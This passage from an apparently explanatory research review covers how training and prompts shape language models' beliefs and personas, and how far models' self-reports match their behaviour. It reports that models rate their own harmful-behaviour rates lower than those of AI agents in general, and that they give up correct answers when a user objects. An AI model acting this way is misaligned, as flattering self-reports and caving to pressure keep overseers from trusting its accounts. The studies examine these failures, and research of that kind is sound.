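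The training also affected how models answered factual questions, which test action better than a questionnaire does. Models trained on reactions that follow from a belief of being incapable answered as many questions correctly as those trained on the opposite belief. But when "I don't know" was an option, they chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. They also stopped more often, instead of trying again, when told they were wrong. Other predictions failed. The belief of being unlovable had no clear effect on behaviour, and models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable divisions more often, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues had expected.

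Much of this effect doesn't require training. Describing the belief in the prompt, in some versions with a single sentence, changed behaviour in the same direction in 14 of the 16 task and model combinations tested. A prompt needs no training examples, but someone has to supply it every time, whereas a trained belief kept 44 to 88 per cent of its original strength in other roles.

### A persona from the start

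Most developers give a model its character after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) began during pretraining by inserting a short first-person reflection into about a tenth of the documents, 51 million reflections in all for their larger model. Each reflection is an assessment of the preceding text based on a written constitution. After pretraining, they trained the model on 300,000 conversations in which an assistant expresses the same values.

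The larger model has 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 points less often than a model that received the same reflections only near the end of pretraining. In a smaller model, the difference was about 4 points.

These values affected answers to the dilemmas only if the later conversations matched the persona in the reflections. If the assistant gave ordinary answers there, the benefit largely disappeared. Minder and colleagues call this connection "persona binding", and it comes closer to Pitt's missing step than Pangolin did. The network has learned a character with certain values, but the assistant still has to take on that character.

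This connection was checked by removing every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model still cited that article at 21 per cent of its usual rate. A model that had never seen the reflections didn't cite it at all, so the first model must have been using something from pretraining.

### Is "I" cheaper than a name?

Hao and Ho's models learned from first-person statements, while Berglund's learned from documents about a named chatbot and did much worse. Hao and Ho's models were also far more capable, and they only had to pick an option, which is easier than carrying out an unfamiliar task as Berglund's did. The difference in results therefore shouldn't be attributed to the first-person wording.

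Wu and colleagues provide a better comparison because they presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows by how many percentage points each presentation shifted three models towards the trained belief in other kinds of situations.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thought ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
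| An entry in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| An example on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The model's own replies had the largest effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model producing the sentences as its own replies, not to grammatical person, because the model's own thought record is also in the first person and had less effect than the report of Sam's thoughts. The experiment varied whose thoughts they were and where they appeared but kept the sentences the same, so Sam's thoughts would also have contained "I".

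Even this distinction between self and other was small. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than those about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse, but only by 2 to 4 points. Judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed about as much as the others, so part of what the models learned was a way to judge people in general.

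When Minder and colleagues trained their smaller model on third-person reflections, it followed the constitution little better than a model trained without reflections, whereas first-person reflections gave a clear improvement. This contrast is the strongest evidence here for first-person wording. But a text generator wrote new reflections for each version, so the two sets may differ in more than their pronouns. The later conversations also contained first-person reflections, which suited the first-person version better. This may explain little of the difference, though, because matching the conversations to the reflections mattered far less for following the constitution than for the dilemmas.

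None of these four studies isolates the effect of wording. A cleaner experiment would train a model on either "I answer in German" or "Pangolin answers in German", placed either in the model's own replies or in ordinary documents. Researchers could then count how many examples each of the four combinations needs before the model answers in German half the time. They would also have to test the model without naming Pangolin in the prompt. A model trained on the Pangolin sentence would then also have to learn that it is Pangolin, which would take additional examples.

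The position of the text may matter more than either sentence. What a model writes in the assistant's turn reaches the user or the tools, so training on text in that position directly changes the part that acts. The assistant's turn would then be something like the connection between JP-B4's name and its wheels. But the marker that opens the turn isn't enough by itself. Minder and colleagues found that using the same marker in pretraining and in the conversations made little difference, while matching the content of the replies made a large difference.

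### Descriptions that fit any model

If a trained self-description can change what a model does, the model's description of itself might also be a good guide to its behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* checked this with nine sets of behavioural tests. In one, a user objected after a model answered a question correctly, and the researchers recorded how often the model gave up the right answer in each academic subject. They also asked the model to predict these rates, then correlated its predictions with its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were no help.

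| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model asked about itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model asked about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model asked about capable AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

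Seeing the questions improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but the model had no advantage in predicting itself. A model's answers about itself predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). When models saw a record of their own past behaviour, they used it less effectively than an outside model given the same record.

Models might fail to describe anything distinctive about themselves because there is nothing distinctive to describe. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much there is with

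model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. For which subjects a model finds hard, the share was only about 0.04, since the models mostly found the same subjects hard. For following company policies in longer tasks, it was as high as 0.97. So there was often plenty to know, and the models' reports missed it.

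The word "you" did affect answers about harmful behaviour. Models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this flattering bias and gave answers that were at least as accurate.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the model then partly described what it had been like before the training. Repeating the training wouldn't necessarily fix this, because each round could change the behaviour again. What Hao and Ho's models learned about themselves also altered their choices. A description can therefore match a model's behaviour because the behaviour has moved towards the description, without any self-observation.

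### One set of weights, two voices

What a model writes about itself depends on the format of the conversation. Assistant models normally receive input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small models questions about themselves with and without the template. The template raised the share of answers with a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", from 36 to 53 per cent, and lowered the share claiming an inner life, with phrases such as "I feel", from 15 to 1 per cent.

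When asked what it was like to be itself, one model denied having feelings with the template and described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it. The weights were the same both times, so neither answer can simply be a readout of them.

In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the network's internal numbers that was associated with disclaimers. Adding it to a model without the template raised disclaimers to at least the level the template produces, and subtracting it from a model with the template reduced them. A random direction of the same size had little effect in two models but lowered disclaimers by 25 points in the third, and nobody has explained why. Claims about feelings had a separate direction, and reducing disclaimers mostly didn't increase these claims. The two behaviors therefore seem to be separate, although the template changes both at once.

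The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may give more consistent answers. The result is still a reason to test self-reports in more than one format, because an answer that changes when a few formatting marks are removed reflects the format as well as the model.

### Where choosing and reporting meet

A correct self-report can still be a lucky guess, or common sense about what most assistants do. To rule this out, researchers can give a model preferences that nobody could guess and look inside the network for a connection between the choice and the report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character has random weights for five features, and the score of an option is

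score = Σ weight × (value − lowest possible value) / (highest − lowest possible value)

Suppose only noise and price mattered, with weights of −100 and −50. A quiet, expensive machine at 0.2 of the range for noise and 0.8 for price scores −20 − 40 = −60. A noisy, cheap one at 0.7 and 0.3 scores −70 − 15 = −85, so Samsa buys the quiet one. The researchers showed the model the options and the right choice, but not the weights. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, they asked it how heavily it had weighed each feature.

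A model with 32 billion parameters learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately report its preferences. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its preferences. The early model was the reverse of Perry's shopper, who could describe the man with the torn sack but didn't act on the description.

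The difference seems to lie partly in where the network keeps the preferences. A network processes information one layer at a time, and in the later version the preferences took effect five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put things into words can use a preference only if it is available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that had never learned to report its preferences well, and its reports improved markedly.

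They also estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns by their cosine, where 1 means identical. Across 32 pairs of models, the average cosine was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, even though both kinds chose well. In the accurate models, the parts that mattered most for one task also had more effect on the other. This is evidence that an accurate report can come from the same information as the choice.

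The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can't yet be used to decide whether to believe a particular model. A report with a low score may still be correct, because the model may have arrived at it in some other way. The preferences also belonged to characters the model was playing, so it's unclear whether the method would work for the model's own tendencies.

Atkinson and colleagues got accurate reports where *Strangers to Themselves* mostly found generic ones, perhaps because they asked different kinds of question. Samsa's dislike of noise affects every choice he makes between washing machines, so the network needs some representation of it each time. How often a model gives in to objections is a rate across many conversations, so the model may have no internal representation of it to report. It would then have to keep count or get the count from someone else.
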